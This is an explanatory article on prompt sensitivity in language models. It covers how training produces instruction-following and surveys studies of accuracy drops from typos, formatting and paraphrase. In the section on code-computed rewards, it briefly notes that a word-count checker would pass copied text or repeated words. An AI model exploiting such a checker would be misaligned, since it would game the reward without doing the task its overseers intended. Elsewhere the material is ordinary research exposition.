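# Brittle Instruction-Following in Language Models: Why Small Rewordings Change Task Success

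## How does a text predictor come to follow instructions?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models. People steer them with a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. Most prompts contain an instruction, such as to translate a letter, repair a function or summarise an article. Models can now follow a wide range of instructions, but they do so inconsistently. Their success can change when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but the task stays the same, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. For example, a typo, a new separator or another phrasing of the same request can turn a success into a failure.

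A language model learns to follow instructions through several rounds of training, not from a hand-written rule, and each round leaves its own gaps. A single request is enough to show these gaps. For example, a user might paste in a news article and type "summarise this in 50 words" underneath.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage and traditionally by far the largest. The developer gathers a vast body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make each token that actually came next more probable. The procedure minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which is calculated the same way for requests as for any other text. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, handles the article and the line below it as the opening of a document that can continue in many ways, including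 with a summary. If the page looks like a school worksheet, another exercise is at least as likely.

GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, behaved much like this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave it a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, one of them about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate a point, so the examples give no failure rate, but they report that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. The model was therefore able to answer, but whether it did so depended on which continuation it generated.

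Whether GPT-3 followed an instruction also depended on the text around it. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before a user's instruction that would make GPT-3 more likely to answer it, and the best text they found improved the outputs markedly. Models were therefore sensitive to wording before instruction tuning, because a base model has little besides the surrounding text to indicate what kind of document it should continue.

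### Instruction tuning, the chat format and the system prompt

Instruction tuning continues the training on example requests paired with good responses. For k pairs, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write the quantity to minimise as

−(1/k) Σ log p(response | instruction).

This is the same loss as in pretraining, but it counts only the response tokens. Some of the pairs will be articles with good summaries, and after training on enough of them, the model continues our request with a summary.

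For this to work, the text has to show where the request ends and the response begins. Developers supply a chat format with a marker that opens the user's turn, another that opens the assistant's turn, and a token that closes the response. The words inside the markers seem to matter little. In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" with A and B, and the tuned model did almost as well. But training has to use the markers consistently, so that an answer becomes the probable text after the assistant's marker.

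The same device allows for a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. A newspaper that offers a summarising tool might use one to require British spelling and forbid adding anything that isn't in the article. The reader who types "summarise this in 50 words" usually doesn't see these instructions, but the model receives them as tokens at the start of the same sequence. Nothing in the format enforces them, and they affect the answer only to the extent that training has made answers depend on text in that position.

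An early large demonstration of instruction tuning came from Google. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took 62 existing datasets, sorted them into twelve kinds of task, and wrote ten templates for each dataset. A template is a fixed wording with a slot for the individual example. They tuned a model of 137 billion parameters on the mixture and named the result FLAN. To see whether it had learned more than the tasks in the mixture, they left one kind of task out of the tuning, tested on that kind, and repeated this for each kind they wanted to test. Without any worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Performance on unseen kinds of task kept rising as they added more kinds to the mixture. For models of 8 billion parameters and fewer, however, the tuning made performance on unseen tasks worse, which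 Wei and colleagues tentatively put down to a lack of capacity. (Later researchers had no trouble in getting models of 7 billion parameters to follow general instructions.)

Suppose the reference summary has exactly the 50 words we requested, or about 70 tokens. The loss adds up one term for each token, and nearly all of those terms concern which word comes next. A model's tendency to run on to 60 words raises the loss mainly in one term, at the point where the reference stops and the model puts its probability on another sentence. Training on many such pairs therefore pushes the model only weakly towards the right length, since a summary that reads like the reference but runs ten words over is nearly perfect by this measure.

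### Preference training

It is easier to recognise a good summary than to write one, and preference training makes use of this. Ouyang and colleagues describe the procedure that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations, which served for instruction tuning on some 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). For each pair of responses its loss is

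−log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two rewards therefore stands for the odds that a labeller would prefer one response to the other: a difference of 1 means a 73% chance, a difference of 3 about 95%. In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty grows as the model moves away from its instruction-tuned version, since a model that chases the score without restraint tends to find responses that score well and read badly.

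Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included example answers.

Given our request, the model might write four summaries, of 48, 55, 62 and 90 words. A labeller will probably rank the longest last. Whether the 48-word summary ranks above the 55-word one depends on whether the labeller counts the words and on which summary reads better. The reward model learns from the ranking even if the labeller didn't count. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints (requirements on the form of a response that can be checked) more often than GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues report that it still had difficulty with some requests, such as those for a summary in a set number of sentences and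 those that combine several constraints.

A reward model only roughly approximates what people want. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some of the labellers predicted the choices of the others in 69.6% of cases, which is close to the human rate. Random error of that size tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that the labellers share does not. The researchers had told labellers to reward modesty about uncertain matters, and they suspect that the reward model came to reward it too broadly. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it.

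### Rewards that code can compute

Code can check a word limit without a human labeller. A few lines can split the summary at the spaces, count the pieces and return 1 for 50 or fewer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning can use that number instead of the reward model's score or alongside it. The number is easy to compute and doesn't depend on how well the summary is written. This is the only stage of training that rewards meeting the 50-word limit in our request separately from the summary's other qualities.

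Whoever writes the checker has to decide what the request means, since "in 50 words" could mean exactly 50, at most 50 or roughly 50. The checker also measures only the count, so 50 words copied from the top of the article would pass, as would 50 repetitions of "the". Developers therefore need another reward to ensure that the output is still a summary. A larger problem is that few instructions have a checker at all. Code can verify a length, a required keyword, the absence of commas or a valid file format, but not "keep it short", "write it for a ten-year-old" or "leave out the gossip", and vaguer requests like these make up a good deal of what people type. Success on easily verified constraints is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow other instructions.

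### Phrasings that training did not contain

Ten templates for each of 62 datasets come to 620 wordings, but users phrase their requests in more ways than that. "Give me the gist, fifty words tops" makes the same request as our example, but it may not resemble anything in the tuning data.

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, measured what happens in such cases. They recruited 36 graduate students in language processing and collected from them 319 instructions for tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and a selection from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tasks. They then compared accuracy under these new instructions with accuracy under instructions that the models had met in tuning. The averages over the groups of tasks were:

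| Model | Instructions seen in tuning | New instructions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The paper reports an average drop of more than five points, but the mean of these figures is 3.8. Even so, accuracy fell for all five models. The seen instructions were also generic, like "pick the correct option", while the students wrote theirs with the task in front of them, which if anything should have favoured the new wording. On MMLU the loss was mostly under a point. Sun and colleagues found that the students' instructions for MMLU were close to the familiar ones in the model's internal representation, while those for BIG-bench were further away. Distance from the training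 phrasings therefore seems to reduce accuracy. Larger models were no more robust to the new wording, at least up to 11 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

On seven BIG-bench datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one, as long as both tasks called for the same form of answer. This result is hard to explain if these models worked from the meaning of the instruction.

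*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested models with more than 30 templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates were sensible. Others were misleading and asked for a different task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news. A third kind put an irrelevant sentence between the two, such as a remark about how long to boil bonito flakes for stock. Models given a few training examples learned as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the sensible ones, which may be because the examples themselves reveal the task. The results without examples are harder to explain. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0, an instruction-tuned model, did about as well with misleading templates as with sensible ones. Only T0++, a version tuned on more datasets, performed differently across all the categories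 of template, and it still scored suspiciously well on the absurd ones.

Together, the two studies describe models that respond to wording changes that should not matter and fail to respond to changes that should, unlike a person who understood the instruction.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, suggest that much of what models learn from instruction tuning is the form of the answer. When they removed everything from the task definitions in the tuning data except the list of permitted outputs, the tuned models performed about as well as models tuned on the full definitions. With little tuning data, an instruction-tuned model reached 43% exact matches on classification tasks, compared with 42.6% for random guessing among the permitted labels and 30% for the untuned model.

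Wei and colleagues found that FLAN did much worse on unseen tasks when they removed the instructions from its tuning data. This is compatible with Kung and Peng's result, because Kung and Peng kept the information about permitted outputs, while Wei and colleagues reduced the instructions to nothing or to the name of a dataset. A model tuned on bare inputs also received its first instruction only during the test. I don't think either result proves that current models ignore meaning.

 

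The obvious remedy is to tune on more phrasings, but different phrasings of one task can pull the same parameters in opposite directions. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found this conflict in 57% of parameters. Still, some evidence suggests that breadth helps. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) compared models tuned on a full dataset with models tuned on the best tenth of it, as chosen by their own selection method or one of four others. The models tuned on the selected tenth scored higher on most benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality. On IFEval, which tests constraints that code can check, the models tuned on the full dataset scored higher in all four combinations of model and data, by margins from one or two points to six and a half.

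Han and Huang found that choosing excellent examples could not make up for dropping the other nine tenths of the dataset. They conclude that following instructions depends more on coverage than on the quality of the examples, but their experiment cannot quite establish this. The full dataset covers more kinds of request, but it also has ten times as many examples, and since every model went through its data three times, the full-data models had roughly ten times as much training. Comparing a tenth that covers many kinds of request with a tenth that covers few would be a better test.

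### Is instruction-following grafted on?

Many people describe instruction-following as a shallow ability added to a text predictor late in training. If they are right, we should expect it to be brittle. But this description combines two claims that are not equally well supported: that a little extra training is enough, and that the ability comes from that training.

The best-known support for the first claim comes from *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Crowd workers judged the tuned model's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that the later stages teach it which formats to use with users.

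Hewitt and colleagues went further and removed the instructions. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model, Llama-2, on LIMA's responses alone, each paired with an empty request. An LLM judge, a second language model that assesses the answers, preferred this model's answers to those of a normally tuned one 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. It preferred the untuned base model's answers only 2.4% of the time. Since the tuning contained no information about which response belongs to which request, the model must have learned that link in pretraining. A direct check supports this. In 80% of cases, the base model gave the correct response to an instruction a higher probability than the response to some other instruction, slightly more often than after instruction tuning. The base model could already match answers to requests, but it gave answers of any sort too little probability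 to produce them.

A model could even learn to follow instructions from the wrong kind of response. A model tuned only on poems wrote ordinary prose when the request called for it and won 23% of comparisons, although one tuned on chess games answered nearly everything with chess moves. Finally, the base model won 24% with its parameters unchanged when the researchers multiplied its probabilities by those of three handwritten rules. The rules made stopping more likely as the response grew, penalised repeated tokens, and shifted the probabilities of 15 particular words.

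So the second claim looks wrong. Much of the ability is in the base model before any tuning, and tuning brings it out. But a win rate of 24% is far from parity, and a judge's preference is a lenient measure. Three rules that don't mention the number 50 can make a model answer our request, but they can't make it count. Zhou and colleagues also measured preference, whereas Han and Huang measured whether responses met stated requirements and found that more data kept helping. It takes very little to make a model answer a request but more to make it do exactly what the request says, and changes in wording disrupt the second ability.

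Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to put the dispute on a firmer footing. They define the complexity of a task, for a given model and a target score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it has access to the model's weights:

C(task at score δ | model) = min { length(P) : score(P, model) ≥ δ }.

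The program's length includes everything it needs to adapt the model, such as tuning examples, extra parameters or a prompt. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they could find. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Reaching the best performance with a base model typically took megabytes to gigabytes. After the later stages of training, a program several orders of magnitude shorter could achieve the same performance.

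This partly supports both sides. Strong performance first becomes achievable in pretraining, as the hypothesis holds, but the later stages do a large amount of work to make it easy to achieve. Whether that work counts as "superficial" depends on how long a program can be and still count as short, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a cutoff.

Evidence from 2023 may also not carry over to current models. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Developers have since added long stages of reinforcement learning, and some recent work finds effects that go well beyond format. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces a decline in models' judgments about a text to the later stages of training. It locates the change partly in the network's early layers, where a change in output style alone would not be expected. *Post-training makes large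 language models less human-like* (2026) reports that tuned models match human behaviour less well than their base models, and that the gap has widened over successive generations of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. This evidence is only indirect, because resembling people is different from following instructions, and part of the widening may come from better base models.

Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were increasingly mixing instruction data into pretraining. They could not rule this out for Llama-2, so they repeated their experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally included any, and got similar results. There is no such assurance for many newer base models, so one that readily learns to follow instructions from a thousand examples may have already seen many more during pretraining.

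## How much does rewording change success?

Sun and colleagues measured losses of about two to six points when they gave instruction-tuned models unfamiliar phrasings. Other researchers have reported effects from under half a point to 76 points. Most of these figures are compatible, because the researchers changed different things about the prompt, tried different numbers of versions, and often reported only the gap between the best and worst versions.

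### Four kinds of change

The request "summarise this in 50 words" can vary in several ways without changing its meaning. A user can mistype it ("sumarise thsi in 50 wrods") or leave stray spaces. A developer can change the layout, for example by putting the article in quotation marks or replacing the colon after "Article" with a line break. Either can add text irrelevant to the task, such as a greeting or a persona ("You are an experienced editor"), or paraphrase the request, as in "give me the gist, fifty words tops".

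Typos and layout changes are unlikely to change the task if the text stays legible, but paraphrases can change it more easily. For example, a 43-word summary satisfies "fifty words tops" but fails "in 50 words" if that means exactly 50. Researchers who study paraphrases therefore have to check that their versions have the same requirements before they can attribute a difference in success to the model.

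### Layout and separators

The best-known early figure concerns layout. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks whose prompts consist of labelled fields, such as "Passage:" followed by a text and "Answer:" followed by a blank. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for composing prompts, that varies the capitals, spaces, separators and option numbering but keeps the labels. For each task they then calculated the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst:

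spread = max accuracy(format) − min accuracy(format).

Testing every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so the program FormatSpread adapts a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. It tries formats on small batches of questions, estimates each one's accuracy, and gives more batches to the formats that might turn out best. It spends half its budget looking for the best format and half looking for the worst.

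With LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. Later papers often cite this figure, but it is the extreme case. When the researchers sampled ten formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a search over 320 formats. Trying more formats can widen the spread but not narrow it, so ten formats give a lower bound on the full range. However, a developer who picks one format at random will usually land between the extremes and lose less accuracy than the spread suggests.

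Sclar and colleagues also found that a good format for one model could be a poor one for another. They compared LLaMA-2-13B with the 70-billion-parameter version. When one model scored at least two points higher than the other under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would score at least two points higher under a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. The choice of prompt can therefore favour one model even when every model is given the same prompt.

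Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed even less. Prompts for MMLU commonly include several worked questions before the real one. Su and colleagues kept all of this text and changed only the character that separates the worked questions. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. MMLU accuracy, in per cent, varied as follows:

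| Model | Lowest (separator) | Highest (separator) | Mean of all separators | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33.68 (&) | 51.99 (line break) | 39.83 | 18.31 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 30.79 (?) | 60.16 (!) | 43.36 | 29.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.53 (#) | 65.02 (!) | 49.73 | 23.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 64.18 (closing bracket) | 80.23 (!) | 73.66 | 16.05 |
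| GPT-4o | 32.97 (?) | 78.59 (@) | 69.30 | 45.63 |

Su and colleagues could make any of the models they ranked come first by choosing the separator. But the spreads in scores come largely from a few unusual characters. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance in GPT-4o's scores, and GPT-4o averages about 70.6% with the other 29 characters. The smaller Llama model had the opposite pattern, doing unusually well with the line break, a conventional separator. The gap between its line-break score and its average score makes up about two thirds of its spread.

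The effect also depended on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same 30 characters produced spreads of only 1.8 to 10.5 points in the four open-weight models. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the spread was 29 points for the smaller Llama model and 40 for the larger one, so the larger model was no more robust. The result matters more to people who run benchmarks and developers whose software assembles prompts from parts than to chat users, who seldom separate worked examples with a question mark.

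### Paraphrase and word choice

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrases with 20 models on 39 tasks, covering 6.5 million instances (an instance is one model's attempt at one question under one wording). GPT-3.5 wrote most of the paraphrases, and a human annotator removed those that were incoherent or no longer fitted the task. The annotator removed about 10% of the paraphrases for LMentry, a benchmark of simple language tasks, and about 16% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, which left roughly 200 wordings per task.

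They were mainly interested in whether different wordings rank models in the same order. To measure this they used Kendall's W. For m wordings and n models, where R_i is the sum of model i's ranks under all the wordings and R̄ is the average of these sums,

W = 12 Σ (R_i − R̄)² / ( m² (n³ − n) ).

W is 1 when every wording gives the same ranking. It approaches 0 when the rankings have little in common, because each model's high and low ranks then cancel out, leaving the models with similar rank sums. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. For the BIG-bench Hard tasks, however, the researchers tested only the larger models and added an example of the answer format to every prompt, which may have made the rankings more consistent. T0++ came first on one of these tasks under one wording and ninth under another.

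Changing a single word can substantially change a model's performance. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks", the performance of Flan-T5-large (780 million parameters) fell by 28% on average, while that of Flan-T5-XL (3 billion) rose by 46%, so neither word is better in general. On seven of the ten LMentry tasks, the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca scored more than one standard deviation higher with the benchmark's original instruction than its average over the paraphrases. Testing it only with the original instruction would therefore have overestimated its performance with other phrasings.

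These results are now mainly of historical interest. The 16 models in the main experiment had between 80 million and 15 billion parameters. The researchers tested OpenAI's models only on a small scale, and found that they were also sensitive to paraphrase.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested the effect of rewording about 100 questions from MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical benchmark. Replacing medical terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", reduced the share of valid responses from 98–99% to about 96%. Restructuring the sentences reduced it to 93–95%. These drops are much milder than the paper's warning that models can change a diagnosis when a user rewords the prompt, and that they often fail when the sentence structure changes.

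Some of that small loss may not come from rewording. One of Alkaeed's examples of a synonym swap changes the meaning, replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body's internal sounds) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used to do it). The paper also defines its main measure as the rate of valid responses but later discusses it as accuracy, and it tests old models, namely GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three biomedical models. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether rewording a medical question would affect current models' answers.

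### Added text

Greetings and thanks can also affect accuracy. *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (2024), an article from USC's Viterbi engineering school, describes a study of 11 tasks in which accuracy varied with such additions and no version of the prompt worked best for every task. The reported differences were mostly small. Prompts that specified no output format had the highest overall accuracy, by a full percentage point, and asking for XML lowered accuracy by a few points. But asking for XML adds a requirement, so that drop is not purely an effect of wording.

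### All four kinds on the same models

Each of these studies used its own models and tasks, so it is hard to tell from them which kind of change lowers success the most. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied all four kinds to the same benchmarks, testing GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight Llama and Qwen models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are the newest models in any of the studies described here, so none of the figures covers later models.

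The main experiment used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Romanou and colleagues changed the questions in 15 ways, which they sorted into four groups:

- Word-level noise consisted of typos, missing function words such as "the", spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
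- Padding put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Added text was a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- For paraphrases, GPT-4o replaced words, changed the sentence structure or rewrote the question freely.

In the default setting, each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typo, far more than careless typing produces. To check that the questions were still answerable, the researchers used an LLM judge on 2,400 questions with typos, missing function words, or merged or split words. It flagged only five as having lost crucial information. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. These checks show that the damaged questions still had the same answers, but not that they were as easy to read. People might also make more mistakes on such text, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

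The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions, averaged over the six benchmarks, and how many points it lost under the most harmful change in each group. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level noise | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
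| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level noise lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points, regardless of model size. Padding was the most harmful change for several open-weight models, mainly because of the quotation marks, but it hardly affected the two commercial models. Seven of the eight models lost little or nothing from paraphrasing, and all three types of paraphrase raised the average scores of both Llama 3.1 models.

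GPT-5 is the exception, losing 5.66 points when prompts are paraphrased. Its losses were oddly uniform, at least 3.5 points for every change except padding. Even spaces around punctuation marks had this effect, though they lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.19 points. Such similar losses from such different changes may have a common cause that has little to do with the particular wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their data can't show whether this is true. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and describe the results as a lower bound on how well it can do.

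The table also exaggerates the differences between groups because each figure is the worst result in its group. There are six kinds of word-level noise but only three changes in each of the other groups, and the worst of six results tends to be worse than the worst of three. When averaged over all the changes in a group, GPT-5's results are almost the same for word-level noise (5.5 points) and paraphrase (5.0 points). Opus 4.5's averages are 3.2 and 0.1 points, so it still tolerates paraphrase well.

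Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Adding five spaces to each end of the text raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 1.46 points, for no obvious reason. The losses also varied widely between benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues repeatedly drew six benchmarks at random from the original six, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the averages. The 95% interval for the loss from paraphrase is 0.69 to 12.35 points for GPT-5 and 0 to 1.49 for Opus 4.5. Scoring may also inflate the losses, as *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues of prompt sensitivity in general. In a separate analysis that left out responses with no readable answer, word-level noise lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy only from 92.00% to 89.21%.

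Accuracy generally fell more when prompts contained more noise. In tests on two large open-weight models, it fell steadily as typos increased, but extra spaces and line breaks at the ends had little or no consistent effect. Combining two kinds of change lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's MMLU accuracy by up to 45 points, and the result depended on the order of the changes.

### Does paraphrase matter less than typos?

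For most models in Brittlebench, a well-formed paraphrase did far less harm than spelling errors. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope better with paraphrase, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. The second possibility matters because users don't write like GPT-4o. The instructions that Sun and colleagues collected from graduate students caused larger losses, though in older and smaller models.

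The type of answer may matter too. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compared spelling errors, changes of template and paraphrases in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They did not measure whether the answers were correct. Instead, they took N versions of a prompt, x_1 to x_N, recorded the model's response y_j to each version x_j, and calculated how much the probability of that response changed when another version took the prompt's place:

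ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) | log [ P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) ] |.

L_j is the number of tokens in the response, and dividing by it makes short and long responses comparable. A model that gave each response the same probability under every version would score 0.

On MMLU, the chat version of Llama 3 had sensitivity scores of 0.09 for spelling errors, 0.13 for paraphrases and 1.05 for templates. The 1.05 means that changing the template typically multiplied or divided the probability of each response token by nearly three. On open-ended requests, the same model scored 0.18 for spelling errors, 0.15 for templates and 0.41 for paraphrases. Templates had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions in all eight models, and paraphrases had the largest effect on open-ended requests in six of them.

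A changed probability doesn't always mean a worse answer, and these models are small. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that paraphrasing affects requests like our summary as mildly as it did in Brittlebench, whose paraphrase figures come entirely from multiple-choice questions.

Brittlebench includes two benchmarks on which models write out their solutions, but Romanou and colleagues tested only two open-weight models on them. On HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs, word-level noise reduced the success rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 37.20% to 0.92%, and that of Llama 3.3 from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models often copied the errors into their code. In one case, a model wrote the variable "number" as "numbe r", so the program could not run even though its logic was sound. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, added text lowered Qwen3's accuracy from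 65.05% to 20.47% but raised Llama 3.3's from 53.75% to 65.58%.

### Rankings

In Brittlebench, changing the prompts lowered some models' scores more than others', so it could also change how the models ranked. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though this figure counts even a swap between two neighbours as a changed ranking.

Rank correlation measures how much the models' ranking changed, with 1 meaning the order stayed the same. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, equivalent to between one and two such swaps. Line breaks at the ends of the text gave 0.63, a substantial reshuffle. Both figures are for prompts without worked examples, and rankings were generally more stable when prompts included examples. Romanou and colleagues do not report how often the order would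 change if they ran the original prompts twice, so some of the reordering could be due to chance.

### Answers that change while the average does not

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose that a model answers four items (single test questions) under four wordings, and that 1 stands for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share correct | Variance within the item |
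|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Accuracy is 50% under every wording, so the spread is zero. But a user who asks question B with wording 4 gets a wrong answer, and would have gotten a correct one with any other wording.

Romanou and colleagues capture this by splitting the variance of the results into two parts. Y is the result (1 or 0), D is the item and P is the wording:

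Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ].

The part before the plus sign measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model. It is the variance of the shares correct, which lie 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 away from their mean of 0.5:

(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.15625.

The part after the plus sign measures how much the result changes within an item when only the wording changes. For an item with share correct p, the variance is p(1 − p), and the average over the items is

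(0 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 + 0) / 4 = 0.09375.

Wording accounts for 0.09375 of the total of 0.25, or 37.5%. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. To score a model on several benchmarks, they divide the sum of the wording parts by the sum of the totals.

The share of variance in correctness that came from wording was around half for most of the open-weight models, large and small, and above a quarter for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The share of items that are unstable, meaning right under some wordings and wrong under others, can be much smaller. For example, a model with 90% accuracy has a total variance of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If half of that came from wording, and each unstable item were right under half of the wordings, 18% of the items would be unstable.

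Brittleness also varied by benchmark. Wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items were the larger source on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models know about equally much of what MMLU and GPQA test, so that robustness to wording now accounts for much of the difference between them.

The score depends on which changes the researchers include, since heavier typos would raise it for every model. It also misses cases where a new wording replaces one wrong answer with another. In addition, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The full formula has a third part for this variation between runs, but estimating it requires running each prompt several times. With one run per prompt, any such variation counts as an effect of wording, so Romanou and colleagues treat their estimate of the wording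 part as an upper bound.

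## How much of the effect comes from scoring and chance?

A measured change in success may come from scoring or chance rather than from how the model handles the new wording. Benchmark software marks each response right or wrong, and it can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer is in an unexpected form. Chat models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that scoring explains much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported.

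### Correct answers that the scoring misses

Many multiple-choice tests use log-likelihood scoring, in which the software records the option the model gives the highest probability, without checking what the model would write. One common version compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next piece of text. This is unreliable when the prompt asks for a reply that starts with something else. For example, one of Hua and colleagues' templates asks for the reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will put nearly all its probability on "I". If it leaves 0.2% for A and 0.1% for B, the software records A, even if the model would have gone on to write "I have chosen option B" and B is correct.

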